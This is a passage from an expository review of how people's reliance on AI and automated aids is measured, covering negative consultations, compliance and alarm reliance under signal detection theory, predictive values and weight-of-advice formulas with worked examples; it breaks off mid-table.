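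The reported effect is probably smaller than the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation. The averages appear to cover all six cases, including three on which both groups received sound advice. If the whole difference between the groups came from the other three, it was about twice as large on those cases. Also, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

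*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a widely cited mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Without unaided readings of the same images, it is hard to say how much of either drop the wrong suggestions caused.

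The experienced readers may also have done better either because they were more willing to reject a suggestion or because they recognised the right rating more often in the first place, and it is hard to tell which. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice in some medical studies. A lower raw error rate on trials where the aid is wrong would not by itself show that experts are less susceptible, since they make fewer errors with or without an aid.

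### Negative consultations

If a study collects initial answers, researchers can count negative consultations, in which a person has the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer (pattern 100). Researchers often divide this count by all trials, including those on which the aid was right. Ana has 8 negative consultations in 100 trials (8%) and Ben has 2 (2%).

Dividing by all trials makes the rate depend on the aid as well as the person. It is the product of three quantities:

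negative-consultation rate = share of trials on which the aid is wrong × share of those on which the person is first right × share of those right answers that the person abandons

For Ana this is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 8%, and for Ben it is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 2%. The last factor in each product equals one minus relative self-reliance. If Ana's aid made half as many errors of the same kind, her rate would fall to 4% even if her behavior didn't change.

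The all-trials rate is useful for estimating how often advice will spoil a decision in practice, if the aid in the experiment errs about as often as the real one. It is a poor way to compare people's susceptibility across studies. For example, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an earlier study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the clinicians resisted bad advice well or rarely received any.

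*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) used negative consultations to test whether explanations make people more or less likely to follow bad advice. In a sequential design, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's prediction.

In one study, the model was originally 98% accurate, and its few errors were hard to detect. The researchers therefore altered some of the input data to produce clearer mistakes, until the model was right on only half of the trials. This avoids unusually hard error items, but the mistakes may become easier to spot than those a real system would make.

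Participants averaged 0.995 negative consultations each, which is 8% of all 12 trials, or 17% of the six on which the AI was wrong. Just over half (53%) had none, so the rest averaged about two. With an aid that erred on only one trial in ten, the same 17% rate would produce negative consultations on fewer than 2% of all trials.

Positive consultations, in which a person changes from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, were less common, at 0.6 per person. This could be because participants' first answers were usually right, which left fewer wrong answers to correct, rather than because wrong advice was more persuasive.

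Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations have two opposing effects on negative consultations. In their statistical model, explanations make the AI seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency is directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But it is also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI is responsible for the outcome, both of which are associated with more negative consultations.

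The randomised part of the experiment provides much weaker evidence. Seeing explanations correlated only slightly with a person's number of negative consultations (r = 0.105). The difference is about 0.3 extra per person over 12 trials, which is not statistically significant with 200 people. The rest of the argument depends on questionnaires completed after the task. People may have followed the AI because they trusted it, but they may also have reported more trust because they had just followed it several times. They received no feedback during the task, so they could not know how often it had misled them.

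## Compliance and reliance as two responses to alarms

An alarm can sound when nothing has happened or stay silent when something has. Both kinds of error misled students in the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. A single error-trial rate would combine the students' mistakes, although different habits may have caused them.

In 2004 Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, distinguished two responses to an alarm. Compliance means acting as the alarm directs when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precaution while it is silent. Most research on AI advice uses "reliance" for any behaviour that follows an aid, so "alarm reliance" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense. A nurse complies by going to the bedside whenever a heart monitor beeps, and shows alarm reliance by doing paperwork because it hasn't beeped. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much alarm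 reliance leads to errors of omission.

### Sensitivity, cutoff and predictive values

If an event occurs, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If no event occurs, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The hit rate is the share of events for which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it sounds.

Signal detection theory explains where these rates come from. A smoke detector measures something that tends to be higher during a fire but also varies from moment to moment, so its readings with and without a fire form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The cutoff, written *c*, is the reading above which the alarm sounds, measured from the midpoint between the curves. Lowering it catches more fires and causes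 more false alarms, but leaves sensitivity unchanged. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An alarm with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56 and *c* = 0.

Neither number tells the nurse how likely it is that a beep means trouble. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are right. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are right. Both follow from Bayes's theorem, which divides the probability of one way of getting an alarm (or a silence) by the total probability of all the ways. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *e* for the share of cases in which an event occurs:

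PPV = *He* ÷ [*He* + *F*(1 − *e*)]

NPV = (1 − *F*)(1 − *e*) ÷ [(1 − *F*)(1 − *e*) + (1 − *H*)*e*]

Suppose the alarm with 90% hits and 10% false alarms monitors 10,000 cases, and an event occurs in 2% of them.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Silence | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 180 ÷ 1,160, or about 15.5%, and the NPV is 8,820 ÷ 8,840, or about 99.8%. More than five in six alarms are false, even though the alarm classifies 90% of cases correctly, because non-events far outnumber events.

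Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the PPV to 65% and barely change the NPV. Raising the hit rate to 99% would remove nine-tenths of the misses but raise the PPV only to 17%. Researchers therefore often treat the PPV as depending on false alarms and the NPV as depending on misses, but the event rate affects both. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) kept the alarm at 80% hits and 40% false alarms and varied only how often events occurred. As the event rate increased from 5% to 81%, the PPV rose from 10% to 90% and the NPV fell from 98% to 41%.

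### Why each response should depend on one predictive value

Once an alarm has sounded, a miss is no longer possible, so how often the alarm misses events has no bearing on what to do. Let *M* be the cost of ignoring a real event and *N* the cost of a needless response. Responding is worthwhile when PPV × *M* is greater than (1 − PPV) × *N*, which is the same as:

PPV > *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*)

The decision to respond to an alarm does not depend on the NPV. If both errors are equally harmful, people should respond only when the PPV is above 50%, so they should ignore the alarm in the example. If ignoring a real event is ten times as harmful as responding needlessly, the threshold drops to 9% and they should respond every time the alarm sounds.

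When the alarm is silent, the same reasoning uses only the NPV. In the example, there are 441 correct silences for every miss, so taking precautions during silence is worthwhile only if a missed event is more than 441 times as harmful as an unneeded precaution.

Either low or full compliance can therefore be sensible. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues asked 56 students to monitor a simulated chemical plant with no way of checking the alarm. The students practised on 100 trials and then saw the alarm's exact record of hits, misses and false alarms. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the threshold for complying was 50%.

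Of the 21 students whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90%, 16 answered at least nine in ten alarms. They also followed nearly all the false ones, so an error-trial rate would suggest extreme overreliance, although no other strategy would have earned them more points on average. For the other 35 students, the PPV was 50% or less. Sixteen of them ignored at least nine in ten alarms, three answered nearly all, and 16 answered only some. Answering only some usually earns fewer points than ignoring every alarm. If 30% of alarms are right, ignoring them all gives 70% correct decisions, while answering a random 30% of them gives only 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A group's average compliance rate does not show these differences in strategy.

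The argument for separate responses assumes that people know both predictive values. Someone who has to learn about an alarm from experience might reasonably infer from a run of false alarms that the sensor is poor and also misses events. False alarms could then reduce reliance without any error in reasoning.

### Measuring attention while the alarm is silent

Reliance on an alarm is hard to observe because it consists of taking no action while the alarm is silent. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) measured it through performance on a second task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge lower on the screen. They had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out. The joystick task needed constant attention, so looking at the gauge made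 tracking worse. Tracking error before any alarm or failure therefore indicated how far students trusted the alarm's silence to mean that the gauge was in range.

After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a gauge failure. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one, giving a PPV of 56% and an NPV of 100%. The miss-prone aid never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures, giving a PPV of 100% and an NPV of 56%. Students knew which kind of error to expect, so those with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to look at the gauge until the alarm sounded.

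| Aid | Tracking error before any alarm or failure | Response time to failures announced by an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98 | 0.41 s |
| None | 131 | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |
| Miss-prone | 182 | 0.37 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 243 | 1.69 s |

The text of the report by Dixon and colleagues swaps the two groups' tracking means, 98 and 131. This must be a slip, since the same sentence says the perfect aid may have improved performance.

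Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms slowed responses, presumably because students checked the gauge first. False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance on the alarm. On trials where nothing failed and the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent, students tracked significantly worse than with the perfect aid, but not significantly worse than with the miss-prone aid.

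The tracking result has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded on nine trials in ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for an alarm, not because they feared a miss. Dixon and colleagues raise this possibility and note that such preparation should have made responses faster, but responses were slower. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because doubts about the alarm could have slowed students more than preparation sped them up.

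By contrast, the same students' key presses showed almost no effect of false alarms on reliance. When the aid was rightly silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid left the key alone 92% of the time, compared with 93% for those with the perfect aid, though the 92% comes from only eight trials per student. The two measures can differ because people can monitor a gauge closely without acting on what they see. An earlier study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), supports the attention measure. It recorded the eye movements of pilots flying a simulated drone and, according to Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the instruments.

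Students let only 5% of the miss-prone aid's misses go by, but acted on 35% of the other aid's false alarms. These error-trial rates make the miss-prone aid look almost harmless, but they don't show that students tracked worse because they were watching for misses.

### Cutoff shifts, response times and confidence

Dixon and colleagues used aids that made only one kind of error, which may have made the contrast between alarms and silences unusually obvious. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used aids that made both kinds. They also compared each response with the person's own behaviour without an aid, because someone who reacts after an alarm might have spotted the problem anyway.

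Sixty students looked at blurred three-by-three grids of digits and decided whether each contained a 3, a task that resembled luggage screening. Half of the grids contained one. Students judged 40 grids unaided, 100 with an aid, another 40 unaided and another 100 with the aid. In the aided blocks, a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue appeared two seconds before each grid. Students gained ten points for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right.

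The measures treat the person, like the alarm, as a detector with a cutoff. A person who trusts a red cue should need less evidence to report a 3, and one who trusts a green cue should need more:

compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after a red cue

alarm reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without cues

Suppose that, without cues, a student reports a 3 on 70% of the grids that contain one and 30% of those that don't, so *c* = 0. After red cues, the rates are 85% and 50%, so *c* = −0.52 and compliance is 0.52. After green cues, they are 60% and 20%, so *c* = 0.29 and alarm reliance is 0.29. A compliance or alarm reliance score of zero means that the cue did not change the cutoff.

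Each student had one of four aids. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the predictive values and the 50% event rate.

| Comparison | PPV | NPV | Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the NPV affect compliance? | 90% | 75% | 69% | 8% |
| | 90% | 95% | 95% | 11% |
| Does the PPV affect alarm reliance? | 75% | 90% | 92% | 31% |
| | 95% | 90% | 89% | 5% |

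Compliance was similar at both levels of the NPV (how often green cues were right), as theory predicts. But reliance depended on the PPV (how often red cues were right; p = 0.004), which should not have affected it. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups, yet when only 75% of red cues were right, students' cutoffs after green cues did not differ reliably from their cutoffs without the aid. False alarms had apparently led them to disregard the green cues.

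In a fuller analysis of the same experiment, the team also measured how much faster students gave correct answers with a cue than without one, and how much more confident they felt on a seven-point scale. After green cues, students saved 0.94 seconds when the PPV was 95% and 0.42 seconds when it was 75%, which again suggests that false alarms reduced reliance. The team describes the smaller saving as practically no reliance, but it is more than two and a half times its standard error. Some of that saving may come from practice, because students completed each unaided block before the aided one.

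Confidence followed a different pattern and did not rise reliably after green cues, whatever the PPV. After red cues it was 0.46 points higher than without cues in the first aided block, but the difference had disappeared by the second. Over the same period, compliance rose when measured by cutoffs but fell when measured by response times, as the time saved dropped from 0.52 to 0.29 seconds. The team writes in its discussion that compliance rose on both measures, but its own averages contradict this. Students may have used the cues more while becoming faster without them, and a confidence rating reflects how hard the grids feel as well as what someone thinks of the aid.

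The experiment had 15 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of the NPV on compliance. The team also did not directly test whether the PPV's effect on alarm reliance was larger than the NPV's effect on compliance. Finding that one effect was significant and the other was not does not show that the two effects differ.

A cutoff shift also shows whether people responded *enough*. If events occur half the time, both errors cost the same and the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the best shift after an alarm is:

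ideal compliance = ln[PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)] ÷ d′

Here d′ is the person's own sensitivity. Replacing the PPV with the NPV gives the ideal alarm reliance. The student in the invented example has a d′ of 1.05, so a red cue that is right 90% of the time should move the cutoff by about 2.1. The actual shift is 0.52, a quarter of that. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where people adjust their cutoff in the direction the aid indicates, but by too little.

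The students in the digit task also underused their aids. In the last block, those with the two weaker aids had a combined d′ of 1.46, compared with 1.93 for the aids alone. With the stronger aids, the figures were 2.39 and 3.03. Every group would have done better by always obeying the cues, even though the groups tested for compliance clearly showed it.

Combined scores like these cannot show whether compliance or reliance fell short. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) used a simulated subway checkpoint to test an aid that graded its warnings by confidence. When the aid was 90% reliable, the six people who used it averaged a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. They may have ignored correct alarms, doubted correct all-clears, or both, but the study did not measure the two responses separately.

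### Conflicting evidence on whether the responses are independent

Other experiments disagree about how much false alarms affect alarm reliance and how much misses affect compliance. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, had people search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable. False alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced alarm reliance, but each kind of error also slightly reduced the other response.

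This crossover bears on the dispute over whether compliance and reliance express one overall level of trust. Dixon and colleagues concede that a single level could explain their own results, because misses might have lowered trust enough to affect tracking but not enough to slow responses to an alarm. Rice's pattern is harder to explain that way. A false-alarm-prone aid produced less compliance but more alarm reliance than a comparable miss-prone one, so a single level of trust would have to be both lower and higher. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, used a similar search task and concluded that only a theory with more than one process fitted the results.

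Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found the separation that Meyer's theory predicts. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 60% or 90% reliable. False alarms affected only compliance, and misses affected only alarm reliance. Yet Chancey and Handley reject the idea that people have one kind of trust for alarms and another for silence. Participants' trust ratings helped account statistically for the effect of false alarms on compliance, but not for the effect of misses on alarm reliance.

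| Study | False alarms reduced compliance | False alarms reduced alarm reliance | Misses reduced alarm reliance | Misses reduced compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | yes | yes (tracking) | yes | no |
| Rice | yes | yes, less strongly | yes | yes, less strongly |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | not reported | yes | not reported | no |
| Manzey and colleagues | yes | no clear sign | yes | no clear sign |
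| Chancey and Handley | yes | no | yes | no |

The studies that report the effects Meyer predicted agree on them. They disagree about other effects, which may be partly because they used different measures. Manzey and colleagues counted whether students acted on a green light, a measure similar to the key presses that showed no effect in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. The design Manzey and colleagues used could also have hidden an effect of false alarms on reliance. They varied only the event rate, so the students whose alarms were least trustworthy also had the most reason to trust the absence of an alarm.

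Changing an alarm's cutoff changes both of its predictive values. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a display that warned of nearby aircraft. In one experiment the basic two-level alert made ten misses and ten false alarms per 80 aircraft, and in another, with a lower cutoff, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. By these counts, the PPV fell from 78% to 72% and the NPV rose from 71% to 82%. With the lower cutoff, pilots complied less but did better at a separate tracking task that stood in for flying. The gain in reliance from fewer misses may have outweighed any harm from the extra false alarms, although a comparison between two experiments is weaker evidence than one between randomly assigned groups. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which four in five non-failures set off an alarm, is therefore a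 poor guide to the effects of moderate changes in a cutoff.

### Are false alarms easier to notice?

A false alarm interrupts people, who can often see at once that nothing is wrong, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms could therefore do more than misses to convince people that an aid is generally unreliable, and so weaken reliance as well as compliance.

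The digit task tested a simple version of this idea. Red and green cues were equally visible, and feedback after every trial revealed both kinds of error. False alarms still reduced alarm reliance, so a difference in what students could see does not explain the effect. The students may have paid more attention to errors that followed red cues, though.

Experiments on simulated baggage screening suggest that false alarms and misses have different effects because of how people interpret the errors. Even when the aid delivered both verdicts as text messages and participants received feedback on every trial, false alarms reduced performance and use of the aid more than misses did. The gap narrowed when the aid's false alarms were presented as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgments. But the effect may not be general, since *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*,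 which also used baggage screening, found no overall asymmetry between false alarms and misses in speed or accuracy.

Wiczorek and colleagues offer another explanation, that people fear missing an event more than reacting needlessly. Any doubt about the aid would then weaken reliance before compliance. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer found some support for this among 72 students who could spend points to look at an image again. Even when alarms and all-clears were both right 80% of the time, students rechecked more often after an all-clear. They did so whether the researchers described the task as cancer screening or as sorting two types of tissue, where neither mistake should seem worse. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the neutral description didn't remove the difference because students were still searching for a 3, which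 made one answer feel like finding something and the other like missing it.

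## Weight of advice in numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a person can go part of the way towards the advice instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Weight of advice (WOA) measures how far they go:

WOA = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, an aid puts the number at 300, and the person settles on 240. They have moved 40 of the 100 coins towards the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their own estimate, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the aid's. The name makes more sense if we rearrange the formula:

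final estimate = WOA × advice + (1 − WOA) × initial estimate

A final answer of 320 goes past the advice and gives a weight of 1.2, while an answer of 180 moves away from it and gives −0.2. Some researchers use absolute differences, which turn the −0.2 into 0.2, as if the person had moved towards the advice.

### How far people usually move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 average weights from 129 datasets with 17,296 people. The overall average was 0.39 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.42), so on average people moved less than halfway toward the advice. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, because people seem to give their own opinion more weight than someone else's. An influential 2006 review reported somewhat lower weights of 0.2 to 0.3, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

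People moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, such as novices, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality, such as experts. Bailey and colleagues write in their discussion that the first two figures did not differ, but their regression found a small significant difference (p = 0.037). All three figures may be too high. When the team corrected for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature, the figures fell to 29%, 36% and 41%, though the evidence for missing studies was weak within each group.

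People also moved further toward the advice on estimates with no certain answer, such as stock forecasts. When the adviser was described neutrally, they moved 55% of the way to the advice on these estimates and 35% on questions with a definite answer.

The average of 0.39 is a poor guide to what any particular experiment will find. Sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation in the weights, and the rest reflected real differences within and between studies. Given the variances Bailey and colleagues report, a new experiment could easily produce an average weight between about 0.07 and 0.71.

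The meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether these people followed advice too much or too little, because the team could determine the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the weights.

### How much weight advice deserves

The right weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. Suppose that both are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent. Let σ<sub>J</sub> be the standard deviation of the errors of the person (the "judge") and σ<sub>A</sub> that of the adviser. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the final estimate's error is:

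variance = (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>J</sub>² + *w*²σ<sub>A</sub>²

As *w* rises from zero, the first term shrinks and the second grows. The variance is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)σ<sub>J</sub>² + 2*w*σ<sub>A</sub>² = 0

best *w* = σ<sub>J</sub>² ÷ (σ<sub>J</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the adviser's 10, the best weight on the advice is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the best weight is 0.2. The table shows the standard deviation of the final error for each case.

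| Weight on advice | Better adviser (person 20, adviser 10) | Worse adviser (person 10, adviser 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.1 | **8.9** |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | **8.9** | 16.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

A high weight is therefore not in itself overreliance. The best weight for the better adviser is 0.8, and even adopting that adviser's estimate completely is more accurate than averaging it with one's own. For the worse adviser the best weight is 0.2, and a person who gives the advice a weight of 0.4 ends up no more accurate than if they had ignored it. Under these assumptions, the break-even point is always twice the best weight. It makes sense to call a weight overreliance when it is above the best one, and harmful when it is more than double the best one.

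Researchers often take 0.5 as the rational weight for advice. This is right when the participant and the adviser are equally accurate, which is a reasonable assumption if the adviser is another participant. It is a bad benchmark for expert advisers, as Bailey and colleagues acknowledge. If the experts' errors were half as large as the participants', the ideal weight was 0.8, and the 0.48 that people gave experts fell further short of the ideal than the 0.37 they gave strangers. If the poor advisers' errors were twice as large as the participants', the 0.32 that people gave them was too much.

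Advisers may differ in accuracy from the people they advise, even when both come from similar groups. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate distances between European capitals and gave some of them estimates from people in an earlier test. The advisers were off by 43% on average and the students by 64%, a gap due largely to a few students' enormous errors. Across three experiments, good advice also improved people's initial estimates on later questions, which they made before seeing any advice on those questions. As people become more accurate, the optimal weight on the same adviser's estimates falls, so a decline in WOA over a session could reflect learning rather than growing distrust.

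People don't know the two standard deviations, and Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out what happens when they are misjudged. Suppose the person with the better adviser thinks the adviser's error variance is three-quarters of their own, when it is really a quarter. They will give the advice a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. The error in their final estimate will have a standard deviation of 10.3, which is better than simple averaging (11.2) but slightly worse than adopting the advice outright (10.0). Someone who saw only the weight could not tell whether this person was stubborn or had misjudged their own ability.

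### When the errors are correlated

If the person's errors and the adviser's have a correlation of ρ, the variance gains a third term, 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ<sub>J</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>, and the best weight becomes:

best *w* = (σ<sub>J</sub>² − ρσ<sub>J</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (σ<sub>J</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>J</sub>σ<sub>A</sub>)

The economists Bates and Granger worked out this approach in 1969 for combining pairs of forecasts, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) recounts. For the person with the better adviser, the best weight changes as follows:

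| Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 |

The weaker estimate adds less as the two sets of errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the person's own estimate is no use. Above that, the best final answer lies beyond the advice, on the far side from the person's own estimate. This is because the person and the adviser tend to err in the same direction, with the person further off, so the gap between their estimates gives some indication of which way the adviser is wrong. If the person is more accurate than the adviser, the best weight on the advice instead falls towards zero and then below it as the correlation rises.

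When a person's initial estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, but the advice helps less as the correlation rises. If the errors of each have a standard deviation of 20, averaging the two estimates reduces it to 14.1 when the errors are independent and only to 17.3 when their correlation is 0.5.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) states that these formulas assume unbiased estimates, weights that add up to one and a penalty that rises with the square of the error. They would need adjusting for a hospital that would much rather have spare beds than run out. *Forecast combinations* cites work showing that the best weights depend strongly on how unequal the penalties are for overestimates and underestimates.

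### Where the ratio breaks down

If the advice equals the initial estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are close, small changes in the estimate produce extreme values. Someone who starts at 298, hears 300 and finishes at 310 has a weight of 12 ÷ 2 = 6, although they probably just reconsidered their initial estimate.

Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare, perhaps under 5% of cases according to the 2006 review, but a few of them can distort an average. Adding one trial with a weight of 6 to nine trials with a weight of 0.4 raises the mean from 0.40 to 0.96, as if the person had adopted nearly all the advice.

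Researchers usually drop the out-of-range values or truncate them, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. In the example, dropping gives 0.40 and truncating gives 0.46. Both are better than 0.96, but either method can introduce its own bias.

A person can ignore the advice and still give a slightly different number the second time. If the advice is always 100 above their first estimate, and their second estimate is 20 higher half the time and 20 lower the other half, the weights are 0.2 and −0.2 and the true average is zero. Truncating turns the negative weights into zeros and gives an average of 0.1, while dropping removes them and gives 0.2. For someone who adopts the advice with the same amount of noise, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2 and the true average is 1. Truncating then lowers the average to 0.9, and dropping lowers it to 0.8.

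Dropping these trials also discards real behaviour. A person who moves away from the advice may have decided that the adviser is useless, and a person who goes past it may have realised that both estimates were too low. Truncating keeps these trials but counts the first person as having ignored the advice and the second as having adopted it.

Another common precaution is to exclude trials where the advice was close to the initial estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment with 69 participants, did this as a check, keeping only gaps of at least five units and truncating the ratios. Its pooled estimates come from a different method, which finds the single weight that best fits all the movements at once. Without limits on the weight, the solution is:

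*w* = sum of (movement × gap) ÷ sum of (gap²)

Weight of advice can be estimated across trials by multiplying each trial's movement (the final estimate minus the initial one) by its gap (the advice minus the initial estimate), then dividing the sum of these products by the sum of the squared gaps. If nine trials each have a gap of 100 and a movement of 40, and a tenth has a gap of 2 and a movement of 12, the result is 36,024 ÷ 90,004, or 0.40. The tenth trial barely affects the result because its gap is so small. This method needs no arbitrary cutoff, but a few trials with very large gaps can dominate the result.

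### Distance from the advice changes the weight

Excluding close advice also changes what a study measures, because people treat close and distant advice differently. Early research suggested that people give advice steadily less weight the further it is from their own estimate, but the main study behind this claim sorted advice into only three groups (near, intermediate and far), which could hide a drop in weight for the very closest advice.

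*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments that covered the whole range of distances. People gave the most weight to advice that was moderately far from their own estimate, and less to advice that was very close or very far away. They were much more likely to leave their estimate unchanged when the advice was close. For example, someone who has guessed 200 may see 204 as the same answer and not bother to adjust.

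The *absolute* movement kept rising with the distance between the advice and the initial estimate. People who receive very distant advice may therefore move further than anyone else and still have a low weight of advice. Someone who ignores close advice, for example by staying at 200 when the advice is 204, can lose at most four units of accuracy, but that trial counts as a complete failure to use advice.

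In three experiments, Ache and Hütter (2016) also found that people gave more weight to distant advice than to close advice. This is compatible with the finding that weights drop again for very distant advice, since comparing two distances can't show whether weights peak between them.

Two groups can differ in weight of advice even if they respond to advice in the same way, because the weight varies with the distance between a participant's initial estimate and the advice. Beginners' estimates tend to be further from a good aid's than experts' estimates are. An experimenter can equalise the distances by calculating the advice from each participant's own estimate, for example by adding 30%. But the adviser's errors then depend on the participant's, so the weight that would be best for independent errors no longer applies.

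Schultze and colleagues found that the closer advice was to people's initial estimates, the more it raised their confidence in their final estimates, even when they gave it zero weight. An aid that repeats someone's mistaken estimate can therefore do harm that WOA does not capture, much like one that confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes measuring how people revise the probabilities they assign to every possible answer, which would reflect changes in confidence as well as in the best guess.

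### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 60% of people ignore it and 40% adopt it. With the better adviser from the earlier table, the typical error would be 12.6 in the first case. It would be 16.7 in the second, unless people were good at spotting when the advice was better than their own estimate.

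In four experiments that Soll and Larrick published in 2009, people chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in close to half of all cases and took the simple average in about 20%, according to Bednarik and Schultze. In most of the remaining cases, they presumably settled on another point between the two estimates. A graph of the weights in such studies typically has one peak at 0, another at 1 and a spread of values between them.

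Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model built for data of this shape, called the dual hurdle model. It splits each response into two stages. In the first, the person declines the advice (a weight of 0), adopts it (a weight of 1) or decides to compromise. The probabilities come from two scores, *D* for declining and *A* for adopting:

P(decline) = e<sup>*D*</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>*D*</sup> + e<sup>*A*</sup>)

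P(adopt) = e<sup>*A*</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>*D*</sup> + e<sup>*A*</sup>)

P(compromise) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>*D*</sup> + e<sup>*A*</sup>)

Each score is a weighted sum of factors that might affect the choice, such as how far the advice is from the person's own estimate or how competent the adviser is. For instance, if e<sup>*D*</sup> is ½ and e<sup>*A*</sup> is ⅙, the person declines the advice 30% of the time, adopts it 10% of the time and compromises 60% of the time.

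The second stage applies only to compromises. The weight then follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with a mean of μ and a separate setting for how tightly the values cluster around it. Both can depend on the same predictors. The overall average is:

average WOA = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

Two invented groups show why the split is useful:

| | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Mean weight when compromising | Average WOA |
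|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
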